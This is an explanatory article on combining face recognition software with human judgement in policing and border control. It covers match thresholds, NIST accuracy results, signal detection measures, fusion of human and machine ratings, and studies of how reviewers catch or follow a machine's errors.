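# Combining Human and Machine Judgement in Policing and Border Control

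## How people and machines compare faces

Police forces and border agencies use face recognition software to help identify people, and in most of these uses a member of staff also takes part in the decision. A hybrid decision system is one in which a machine's output and a person's judgement both shape a single decision. At an automated passport gate, for example, a camera photographs the traveller, and software compares the photograph with the one stored in the passport's chip. The word "match" appears on the screen of the officer supervising the gate. The officer looks at the two faces, sees nothing wrong, and the traveller walks through.

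When software matches a traveller's face to a passport photo and a border officer accepts the result, it is not obvious whose judgement that is. The software compares the faces, but someone at the agency has chosen how alike two faces must be to count as a match, and the officer can overrule the result. If the passport belongs to a stranger, the software, the agency and the officer all had a part in the mistake. The size of the officer's part depends on details that vary between systems, such as whether the officer looks at the faces before or after seeing the software's result. Laws in some places require a person to take part, but that alone does not settle how much the person's judgement counts, since people who check a machine's answers often miss its errors.

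### From two photographs to one number

The gate checks whether two face images show the same person, which is a one-to-one comparison. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the main public tests of face recognition, calls this verification and gives unlocking a phone as another example.

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, divides facial recognition into three steps. The software first finds the face in the image. It then extracts features from the face and turns them into a template, which is a list of numbers. Finally, it compares the template with another and produces a similarity score, which is higher when the faces are more alike. The second step uses a neural network that is trained to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person and dissimilar templates from photographs of different people. A common way to score a pair of templates is to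 treat each as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction.

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which algorithm produced it. POST reports that some British police camera systems ignore any score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two images show the same person, and a threshold of 0.6 could be much stricter or laxer with another company's algorithm. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, used four commercial algorithms, so they calculated separately for each one which score corresponded to a given error rate.

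The 0.6 in the police systems is a threshold, the similarity score above which the system declares a match. It can go wrong in two ways. A false match occurs when two different people score above the threshold, and a missed match occurs when two photographs of one person score below it. For a threshold *t*:

- false match rate = the share of different-person pairs that score above *t*
- miss rate = the share of same-person pairs that do not

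Some strangers look very alike, and some photographs of the same person look quite different, so the scores for different-person pairs and same-person pairs overlap a little. Raising *t* reduces false matches but increases missed ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better algorithm or better photographs can reduce both at once. Where to set *t* therefore depends on how much harm each error does. As NIST points out, a threshold that is too low would let anyone open your phone, while one that is too high would keep locking you out, which is a small nuisance if you can type a password instead. When police search a database for fingerprints from a crime scene, a missed match may leave the culprit unidentified even though their prints are in the database, and a false match may link the prints to an innocent person.

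### Searching a whole database

Police often have a photograph but no name to check it against. They then need a one-to-many search, which compares one face image with a whole database to find possible matches. Because each search involves a very large number of comparisons, and any of them could be wrong, a search is more likely to produce an error than a single comparison is.

If the false match rate is *f* and the database holds *N* faces, a search for someone who is not in it will produce about *N* × *f* false matches. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. At a false match rate of one in a million, which is strict for a passport gate, a search for someone not in the database would return about 16 or 17 wrong people. To return only one wrong person per thousand searches, *f* would have to fall to about six in a hundred billion. This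 estimate is rough because it assumes the records show unrelated people with one photograph each, but it shows why Edakoth and colleagues say that a one-to-many search needs a higher threshold than a one-to-one comparison for the same level of security.

A threshold that high will discard some correct matches, especially when the photograph is poor. The alternative is to set no threshold and return the highest-scoring faces in order, as a candidate list. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) calls a search with a threshold "identification" and one without "investigation". An investigation search always returns faces, even when the person in the photograph is not in the database. Someone then has to look at the list and be willing to conclude that none of the faces matches.

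### How accurate the machines are

NIST continuously tests one-to-one algorithms and now lists 451 developers. It fixes the false match rate at a very low level and measures how many true matches each algorithm misses. The table gives results as of 19 October 2026. They come from the transcription in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* by Neurotechnology, a vendor with its own algorithm in the test.

| Photographs compared | False match rate held at | Miss rate, best algorithm | Miss rate, median developer |
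|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots taken 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa photo and border photo, heads turned 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unsupervised kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

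The best algorithms have little left to gain on good photographs. In March 2023 the lowest miss rate for visa and border photos was already 0.16%. Twelve years of ageing barely affects their accuracy, but badly taken pictures reduce it. At the kiosks, nobody supervises the camera, many faces tilt downwards and some are partly out of the frame. The best algorithm misses about 33 in every 1,000 true matches there, and the median developer's algorithm misses about 132.

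Accuracy also differs considerably between products. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one algorithm ranked 112th on border photos in the March 2026 round, with a miss rate of 1.08%, roughly four times the best figure in the October table.

Recent public figures for one-to-many searches are less complete. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's largest test, a search of 12 million identities, and had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. This figure is relative to its own earlier result, so it does not give the actual error rate. The most recent public error rate is from July 2024, when the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State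 of the Art* (2024). The threshold in that test allowed a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database.

Accuracy figures for searches without a threshold are easy to misread. According to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, the algorithm ranked 11th in March 2025 put the right person at the top of the list in 99.93% of searches that compared webcam images with 1.6 million mugshots. The percentage covers only searches for people who were in the database, and a detective with a picture of an unknown suspect does not know whether the suspect is in it.

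The one-to-one table has a similar limitation. Its false match rates come from pairing each person with others of the same sex in the collection, most of whom look nothing like them. A careful impostor borrows the passport of someone who looks similar, and will pass the threshold more often than one time in a million. The rates are also averages over very different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists how both kinds of error vary with age, sex and race.

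### How accurate people are

People are very good at recognising faces they know, even from bad pictures, but border officers and police reviewers mostly look at strangers, which is much harder. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, put the usual error rate for unfamiliar faces at more than 10%. They also cite an experiment by White and colleagues in which people compared one face with eight similar faces picked by an algorithm. Fewer than 70% of the answers were correct. An error rate of 10 to 30% is a fair working figure for standard tests, depending mostly on how hard the faces are to compare.

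People vary widely in how well they compare faces. Super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability with faces, do better than the general population. So do trained forensic examiners, who learn to distrust their overall impression and compare facial features one at a time. Examiners may have weeks or months for a case, while security staff may have only seconds. Edakoth and colleagues note that many people who review face recognition results have no formal training in comparing faces. Most people are also worse with faces from racial groups they have less experience with.

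The human error rate of 10% and the machine's 0.14% are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty. The standard tests for people consist largely of pairs of similar age, sex and race, and researchers often pick the hardest ones, while NIST's different-person pairs are mostly easy. Still, the best algorithms outperform ordinary people on unfamiliar faces, and Howard and colleagues describe them as rivalling trained examiners. People can also use other evidence. A reviewer can notice a scar or a tattoo that the algorithm may ignore, and an officer at a gate can see that someone is behaving oddly.

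### Sensitivity and response bias

An error rate alone does not show whether an officer is poor at telling faces apart, or good at it but inclined to let people through. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures the ability and the inclination separately. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the observer an impression of likeness, and that the observer answers "same" whenever that impression exceeds a personal cut-off.

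Two measurements are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that the observer calls "same", and the false match rate, here the observer's own, is the share of different-person pairs that the observer calls "same". Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false match rate)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false match rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A higher d′ means the observer is better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, and a d′ of 0 means the observer is guessing. A negative c means the observer leans towards answering "same", and a positive c means the observer leans towards "different".

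Suppose two officers each judge 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs. Officer A answers "same" to 90 of the same-person pairs and 20 of the different-person pairs, which gives d′ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c = −½ (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. Officer B answers "same" to 80 of the same-person pairs and 10 of the different-person pairs, so d′ is again 2.12 but c is +0.22. Both officers make 30 mistakes in 200 and are equally good at telling faces apart. At a border, however, A would wrongly challenge 100 of every 1,000 honest travellers and B would wrongly challenge 200, while A would let through twice as large a share of the impostors.

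An observer's cut-off does the same job as an algorithm's threshold, and the same formulas can be applied to both. The best result in NIST's visa and border test gives a d′ of about 7.7 and a c of about +0.9, a strong leaning towards "different". The d′ makes the algorithm look better than it should, because its different-person pairs were easier. An agency can set an algorithm's threshold to several decimal places and it will stay there, whereas a person's cut-off moves with the task. Howard and colleagues cite a mock line-up study in which people demanded more likeness before answering "same" when they saw the faces one after another than when they saw them together.

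Researchers often ask for a rating instead of a yes or no, such as on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". They can then count only the most confident "same" ratings as "same", and lower the cut-off one step at a time to include less confident answers. Each cut-off gives a hit rate and a false match rate, and plotting these pairs traces a curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures sensitivity without depending on any one cut-off. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

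### Who judges first, and who has the last word

An interaction pattern is the fixed order and form of the exchange between person and machine. Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, reviewed 105 studies of people making decisions with the help of AI, and their vocabulary makes a useful distinction. To "predict" is to answer from the facts of the case alone. To "decide" is to settle the outcome after taking someone else's help into account. In the studies they reviewed, either the person or the machine might predict, but it was typically the person who decided. Policing and border control rely on a handful of patterns:

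- The machine judges first and a person checks: the officer sees the algorithm's answer beside the two faces and confirms or rejects it.
- The person judges first and the machine comments: the officer commits to an answer, then sees the algorithm's and may revise.
- Person and machine judge separately, and a rule such as averaging their ratings combines the two answers, a procedure known as fusion.
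- The machine handles the easy cases and passes on the rest: clear scores settle the matter, and a person sees only the doubtful pairs.
- The machine returns a candidate list, from which a reviewer picks one face or none before an investigator takes over.
- The machine raises an alert when a face in front of a street camera resembles one on a watchlist, and officers nearby decide whether to stop the person.
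- The machine scores future risk, such as the chance that a defendant will commit another offence, and a judge or officer weighs the score; this pattern need not involve faces at all.

The same equipment can be used for more than one of these arrangements. If the officer at the passport gate looks at every pair of faces, the software compares them first and the officer checks the result. If the gate opens automatically on a match and sends only rejected travellers to the desk, the software handles the easy cases and the officer handles the rest. The officer then mostly sees honest people whose photographs came out badly, and never sees an impostor whom the software has accepted.

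## When combining two judgements improves accuracy

Fusion is the easiest arrangement to analyse, because neither the person nor the machine can influence the other's judgement. An agency would hope for complementarity, meaning that the combination is more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. At a passport gate with good software, the combination will easily beat the officer, but beating the software is harder. Where the combination fails to do so, the agency would make fewer mistakes by using the software alone.

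### Averaging two ratings

Signal detection theory predicts when averaging will help. Take a machine with sensitivity d₁ and a person with sensitivity d₂. Impressions of likeness vary even among pairs of the same kind, because of lighting, age and chance resemblance. Measure each judge's impressions in units of that judge's own spread (the standard deviation), so that each has a variance of 1. Same-person pairs then score d₁ higher than different-person pairs with the machine, on average, and d₂ higher with the person. Adding the two scores has two effects:

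- The gap between same-person and different-person pairs becomes d₁ + d₂.
- The variance becomes 1 + 1 + 2r, or 2(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the two judges' errors.

Sensitivity is the gap divided by the spread, so the combined judgement has

d′ = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + r))

Averaging the two judgements instead of adding them halves both the gap and the spread, so the sensitivity stays the same. The correlation r is 0 if a pair that misleads the machine is no more likely than any other to mislead the person, and 1 if the same pairs mislead both to the same degree.

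Suppose the machine has a d′ of 3 and the person a d′ of 1.5. With r = 0, their average has a d′ of 4.5/√2, or about 3.18, which is better than the machine alone even though the person is only half as sensitive. With r = 0.3, the average has a d′ of 4.5/√2.6, or about 2.79, which is worse than the machine alone. If every judge leans equally towards "same" and "different", the machine alone gets 67 of every 1,000 pairs wrong, while the average gets 56 wrong when r = 0 and 81 when r = 0.3.

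Rearranging the formula shows that the average beats the better judge only if d₂/d₁, the ratio of the weaker judge's sensitivity to the stronger's, is greater than √(2(1 + r)) − 1. This threshold is 0.41 when r = 0 and 0.61 when r = 0.3. Pairs of people seem to have a similar limit. According to *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, Bahrami and colleagues had two people share their confidence about which of two displays contained an odd target. The pair outperformed its better member only when the weaker member had at least 0.4 times the stronger one's sensitivity.

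Some correlation between human and machine errors is hard to avoid in face matching, since a blurred photograph or a pair of lookalikes makes the task harder for both. But people and machines also make partly different errors. In medicine, researchers compared more than 40,000 human and machine diagnoses, and the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes the success of mixed groups to errors that differ systematically and cancel out.

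The calculation also depends on the judges giving ratings. Suppose they answer only "same" or "different", and a pair counts as a match only when both answer "same". With the same two judges and r = 0, false matches fall from 67 to 15 per 1,000 different-person pairs, but missed matches rise from 67 to 278 per 1,000 same-person pairs. The d′ of this rule is about 2.75, lower than that of the machine alone. These answers leave out how sure each judge was, which averaging needs.

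### Giving the better judge more weight

A plain average gives the weaker judge as much say as the stronger one. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives the formula for the best possible weighting in a team of any size. For two judges it reduces to

d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)]

with weights in the ratio (d₁ − r·d₂) to (d₂ − r·d₁). The table applies both formulas to the machine with a d′ of 3 and the person with a d′ of 1.5. Errors are per 1,000 pairs, again with no leaning either way.

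| Correlation r | Plain average: d′ | Errors | Best weights, machine to person | Best-weighted: d′ | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.18 | 56 | 2 to 1 | 3.35 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 2.79 | 81 | 4.25 to 1 | 3.07 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 97 | 1 to 0 | 3.00 | 67 |

In theory the best-weighted combination never does worse than the better judge, because it can always give the other a weight of zero. But finding the weights requires estimating d₁, d₂ and r from cases with known answers that both judges have rated, and ordinary casework supplies few of those. The estimates are also imprecise. If a reviewer with a true d′ of 1.5 gives yes-or-no answers to 84 test pairs, the estimated d′ could easily be 0.6 too high or too low, which is enough to put the reviewer on the wrong side of the break-even point. The right weights change whenever the agency hires a new reviewer, updates the algorithm or starts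 receiving worse photographs.

Letting people choose the weights as they go only partly solves the problem. In Sorkin's experiments, people used one another's answers well when they knew how able and how biased each person was. But they gave too much weight to groups of agreeing sources, even when those groups provided no more information.

### The 2018 test of forensic examiners

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence for combining human and machine judgements of faces. The study tested 184 people and four algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The human participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale. Students did the test in one sitting, while the other participants had three months and could use their own tools.

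The study measured accuracy by AUC, which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen same-person pair as more alike than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting half. The median AUC was 0.93 for forensic examiners, 0.87 for trained reviewers who work faster, 0.83 for super-recognisers, 0.76 for fingerprint examiners and 0.68 for students. The algorithms' AUCs rose from 0.68 for one published in 2015 to 0.96 for the better of two from 2017.

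Phillips and colleagues then averaged each examiner's ratings with each algorithm's rescaled scores. With the best algorithm, the median AUC rose to 1.0, higher than for two examiners combined. Adding the 2015 algorithm, which was far less accurate than a typical examiner, did not improve on the examiner alone.

The perfect median comes from a test of only 20 pairs, twelve of the same person and eight of different people. An AUC of 1.0 means that all the same-person pairs scored above all the different-person pairs. The researchers picked the pairs for their difficulty, taking eight from a pool on which algorithms from 2006 had failed systematically. The study shows that a good examiner and a good algorithm can correct each other's mistakes on hard pairs, but the test is too small to show how often they would do so in casework.

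### Which people to combine with a machine

In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) examined which people's judgements are worth combining with a machine's. They used answers from an existing test in which 73 people each saw 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds per pair and rated them on a five-point scale. In half the pairs, both faces belonged to the same person. The participants were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 people who had attended a meeting on facial identification but had no training in it. The machine was the 2015 algorithm from the earlier study, where it had done no better than students. On these easier pairs it reached an AUC of 0.947, higher than most of the participants.

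The researchers combined each person's judgements with the machine's by rescaling the machine's scores to the range of the human ratings and averaging the two for each pair of faces. They defined the benefit as the AUC of the average minus the AUC of the more accurate judge alone. The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between person and machine grew, with a correlation of −0.90. Pairs of people showed the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.74. Phillips and colleagues call this the proximal accuracy rule, which says that two judges should be combined only if they are about equally accurate.

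The researchers then found that averaging could still improve accuracy when a person's AUC was up to 0.092 below the machine's. Someone scoring 0.855 could therefore still improve on a machine scoring 0.947. The resulting selective rule averages a person's judgement with the machine's if the gap is 0.092 or less, and otherwise uses the machine's alone. It reached an average AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.962 when everyone was averaged with the machine. The difference in averages is small, but the selective rule protects against the worst cases. When everyone was averaged with the machine, 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the machine alone, and the lowest scored 0.874. Under the selective rule, none fell below 0.947.

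The researchers repeated the analysis on the 2018 data, using the best algorithm from that study. The table shows average AUCs for both tests.

| | 73 people, 84 pairs | 184 people, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective fusion | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Best pairing of people, no machine | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Largest useful gap in AUC | 0.092 | 0.188 |

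On the second test, averaging everyone's judgements with the machine's was less accurate than using the machine alone. On the first test, ideally matched pairs of people did as well as people working selectively with the machine, but the researchers chose the partners after seeing how well every possible pair had done. Random pairs averaged only 0.946 on the first test and 0.874 on the second.

The largest useful gap doubled from one test to the other, so an agency could not simply adopt 0.092 as its rule. The averaging formula suggests that the gap grew because the two judges' errors were less correlated in the second test. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.947 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.29 and an AUC of 0.855 to about 1.50. At the largest useful gap, the weaker judge then has about 65% of the machine's sensitivity, which is the break-even point for errors that correlate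 by about 0.37. The same conversion for the second test gives 43% and a correlation close to zero. This is a rough estimate, since rescaling the scores to a common range does not give the two judges exactly equal weight. But it is consistent with how the researchers chose the second set of pairs, partly from cases that older machines had got wrong.

The gap in AUC at which averaging stops helping will also change as machines improve. A machine with an AUC of 0.999 has a d′ of about 4.37. A person whose AUC is 0.092 lower has a d′ of about 1.87, and with a correlation of 0.37 their average would have a d′ of about 3.77, which is worse than the machine alone. The best algorithm in NIST's visa and border test has a d′ of about 7.7, so a person would need a d′ of about 3.2 for plain averaging to improve on it, even if their errors were uncorrelated. People would do better on NIST's easier pairs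 than on a laboratory test, but the number of people who can help this way is probably falling.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 0.969. Phillips and colleagues used the same answers to set the limit and to measure the gain, so the rule would probably do a little worse on new cases. Each test involved a single algorithm, from 2015 or 2017. In the main test, half the pairs showed different people, whereas few travellers at a border are impostors. AUC does not depend on that proportion, but it covers every possible cut-off, including ones that would stop half of all honest travellers. An agency has to pick one cut-off for the combined score and needs to know the error rates at that cut-off.

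The selective rule sorts people, but an agency could also sort cases. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (Knoche and Rigoll, 2023) tested a rule that kept the machine's answer unless its confidence was low and the person's was higher. The 60 participants never saw the machine's answers. The gains were mostly small, and largest where the machine was weak. On 6,000 pairs of faces with masks, one algorithm's accuracy rose from 73.53% to 75.88%, or about 141 more correct answers, which required 1,871 human decisions. The strongest algorithm on the same pairs rose from 91.30% to 91.35%, or about three more correct answers, which required 325 human decisions. Knoche and Rigoll chose the rule's settings by trying them out, so these gains may be slightly overstated.

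### What happens when the person sees the machine's answer

Most research on people working with AI does not test fusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

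The combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. The result depended strongly on which was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments with the same design in which combining human and AI judgement reduced accuracy on one task and improved it on another, compared with the better of the two alone. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. If so, combining the two would probably reduce accuracy in face recognition, because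 the best algorithms outperform most people.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these results are mainly about people taking advice. They are sometimes quoted as evidence that people and AI do not complement each other, but they do not show that a rule for combining separate judgements would fail. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) say in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that complementarity is well documented when a statistical method combines independent human and AI judgements.

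Berger and colleagues also reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The combination did better with this feedback than without it, by 0.34, though the uncertainty range just included zero. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, the combination scored 0.30 above its better member with feedback and 0.31 below it without. No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Feedback would also be hard to provide at a border, because an officer who lets an impostor through will seldom find out.

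A much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the same overall pattern. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. This research did not measure face recognition software directly, but the evidence on face matching is similar. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had seen a face recognition system's answer with several statistical models for combining the two judgements. The people's performance was closest to that of the least efficient models, and worse than that of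 the system alone.

### Why agencies use review anyway

Despite this, agencies usually have a person check the machine's answer. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, say many such workflows are meant to have a human operator correct the system's errors before anyone acts on them. Fusion would often be more accurate, but it fits badly with how agencies work.

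Suppose an officer thinks two photographs probably show different people, but the algorithm gives the pair a very high similarity score, and averaging the two judgements gives "same person". If the police then make an arrest, they act on a conclusion that the officer who compared the faces does not believe. It is unclear who should answer for the arrest if it is wrong. Review at least leaves the final decision to a named person, and some laws depend on this, such as the EU rule that two people must confirm certain matches. An agency could let the officer overrule the average, but that would be a form of review.

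An average is also hard to explain. Forensic examiners write reports that may support a prosecution, and they can be questioned in court about the ears or scars they compared. No one can explain a combined score of 4.2 out of 5 in the same way, even if such scores are right more often than the examiner is. The agency could give the method's error rate instead, but measuring it would require a large test on similar photographs.

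Fusion also adds work, because a person must rate every pair before seeing the machine's answer. Knoche and Rigoll's participants took about 11 seconds per pair. At that rate, 1,000 travellers would take about three hours, which would defeat much of the purpose of an automated gate. In a database search, the person's judgement cannot be fully independent, because the candidate list contains only faces the machine scored highly.

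Forensic laboratories have the fewest of these problems. Their examiners already work slowly and often have a colleague check the result. An examiner could record a rating before seeing the algorithm's score, and the laboratory could report the examiner's reasons alongside the combined result.

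## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

When a machine wrongly matches two faces, the person checking its answer has to notice that the faces belong to different people, and then act on that impression despite the machine's answer. Researchers have studied these two steps separately. Some have shown people a machine's false matches without revealing its answer, and others have shown people pairs of faces with an answer attached.

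### Spotting false matches without seeing the machine's answer

The false matches that reach a reviewer are the pairs of strangers with the highest similarity scores. If people and software rely on similar features, reviewers will find these strangers hard to tell apart too. A stricter threshold should make the reviewers' task harder, because only the closest lookalikes will reach them.

Edakoth and colleagues tested this directly with 801 untrained members of the public and four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. The team used each algorithm to compare passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people with one another, then sorted its highest-scoring different-person pairs into three bands. The loosest band held pairs that would pass a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 but fail one of 1 in 10,000. The middle band ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the strictest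 from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. Each participant rated 12 pairs from one algorithm, with no time limit. Nine pairs showed different people, three from each band, and three showed the same person. Participants did not see the algorithm's scores or answers.

Participants accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band, about 10% in the middle band and 21% in the strictest. Their d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.70 and then to 1.24. The acceptance rate more than doubled, but the share of false matches that people caught fell from about 91% to 79%, not by more than half as the paper's discussion describes.

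Participants with no training caught four in five of the closest lookalikes, which is a respectable result, but they recognised only 67% of the true matches, with "I am not sure" counted as "different". Officers who challenged a third of all honest travellers would cause severe delays at a border. They should wrongly challenge a much smaller share in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the lowest-scoring true matches above the strictest threshold. Participants may also have been readier to answer "different" because they saw three times as many different-person pairs as same-person pairs.

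The participants' response bias, c, fell from 0.46 in the loosest band to 0.18 in the strictest. Edakoth and colleagues interpret this as a weaker leaning towards "different", which is doubtful because the pairs came in random order and participants did not know which band they were judging. The simpler explanation is that participants accepted more false matches in the strictest band because the faces were more alike. The hit rate in every calculation came from the same true matches, so accepting more false matches automatically lowers both d′ and c.

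In the strictest band, the published d′ and c values imply that people accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the four algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the fourth. Reviewers might therefore help an agency considerably more with one product than with another that is equally accurate. However, each algorithm contributed only three pairs per band, so one pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference. About 200 people rated each set, so the figures are precise for those pairs but not for an algorithm's false matches in general.

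### Combining a strict threshold with review

At a stricter threshold, reviewers catch a smaller share of false matches but receive far fewer of them. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches: about 900 in the loosest band, 90 in the middle band, 9 in the strictest and 1 that scores higher still. At the acceptance rates in the study, reviewers would wrongly accept about 77, 9 and 2 from the three bands, or roughly 90 in all. The table repeats the calculation for stricter thresholds.

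| False match rate at the threshold | False matches before review | False matches after review | Share surviving review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 90 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 12 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 | over 20% |

The last row is a range because the study did not test pairs scoring above the strictest band. Even if people accepted all of those pairs, the strictest threshold would still leave about one-thirtieth as many errors as the loosest. Raising the threshold also causes few extra missed matches when the software and photographs are good. All four algorithms missed at most 1% of true matches at every threshold in the study.

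These estimates probably understate what reviewers can do, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the three highest-scoring pairs in each band. By a rough count, the loosest band held 2,000 pairs per algorithm and the strictest 20. The pairs chosen from the loosest band were therefore especially untypical, and fewer than 90 false matches might survive review in practice. But all the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, and police images often are not. A police database is also much larger than the study's collection, so a search of it can turn up closer lookalikes.

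### How the machine's answer affects the reviewer

Reviewers often know what the machine decided. This creates a risk of automation bias, which means following a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) ran three experiments to test how well people catch a machine's mistakes. In each, 30 students compared 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people, since impostors are rare at a border. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for 20%.

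In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels, but the labels still affected their answers. Accuracy on same-person pairs was 81% with a right label and 72% with a wrong one, and on different-person pairs it was 69% and 61%. In the second experiment, the researchers warned students that some labels were wrong and asked them to check each pair carefully, but the labels had an even larger effect. Accuracy on same-person pairs was 85% with a right label and 66% with a wrong one, and on different-person pairs it was 70% and 48%. Students were right about 69% of different-person pairs labelled "unresolved", so compared with that label, a right label raised accuracy on these pairs by only 1 percentage point and a wrong one lowered it by 21.

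The third experiment gave students reason to trust the labels by including no wrong ones in the first two thirds of the test. After that, accuracy on same-person pairs was 25 points lower when the label was wrong than when it was right, and accuracy on different-person pairs was 39 points lower. The 39-point figure is unreliable because each student saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label. Accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs was clearly lower than in the first experiment, but the difference from the second experiment could have been due to chance.

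Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students may have been attending to the labels instead of the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this explanation using signal detection theory. If a label distracts people from the faces, they should become worse at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs, which would lower d′. If people treat the label as extra evidence, d′ should stay the same but their cut-off should move, so that they need less likeness to answer "same" after a "same" label and more after a "different" one.

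In one study, 343 volunteers each rated 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group saw no labels, and the others saw "same" or "different" labels that supposedly came from either a computer or a person. The labels were right only half the time, so they gave no information. People wrongly accepted 25% of different-person pairs with a "same" label, 17% with a "different" label and 19% with no label. Their ability to tell matching from non-matching pairs, measured by d′, was 1.24, 1.38 and 1.39 respectively, and these differences could be chance. The labels did affect how readily people answered "same", measured by c, where a lower value means more readily. It was 0.05 after a "same" label and 0.27 after a "different" one, a difference too large to put down to chance. In the middle of the seven-point scale, this shift was enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same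 person".

The volunteers could therefore still see the differences between the faces about as well as before, but a label changed how much difference they needed to see before deciding that the faces belonged to different people. The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though 18% of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone and only 8% said the same of computers. Automation bias in face matching may be part of a more general tendency to go along with an earlier answer.

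### Why people with an accurate machine do worse than the machine

Labels that are right half the time mostly replace one kind of error with another, and overall accuracy in the experiment by Howard and colleagues stayed between 73% and 75%. An accurate machine should help much more, because most of its labels push people towards the right answer. Carragher and Hancock (2022) measured how much in five experiments with members of the public, reported in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the machine's answer to each pair shown. A control group in each experiment judged both sets without help. The machine's answers came from a real algorithm that had made no mistakes on these pairs, so in most of the experiments the researchers created some by reversing its answers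 on the pairs closest to its threshold.

| Accuracy of machine alone | Detail of the experiment | People alone | People with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Machine gave an answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Machine also gave a similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Participants knew the machine's accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
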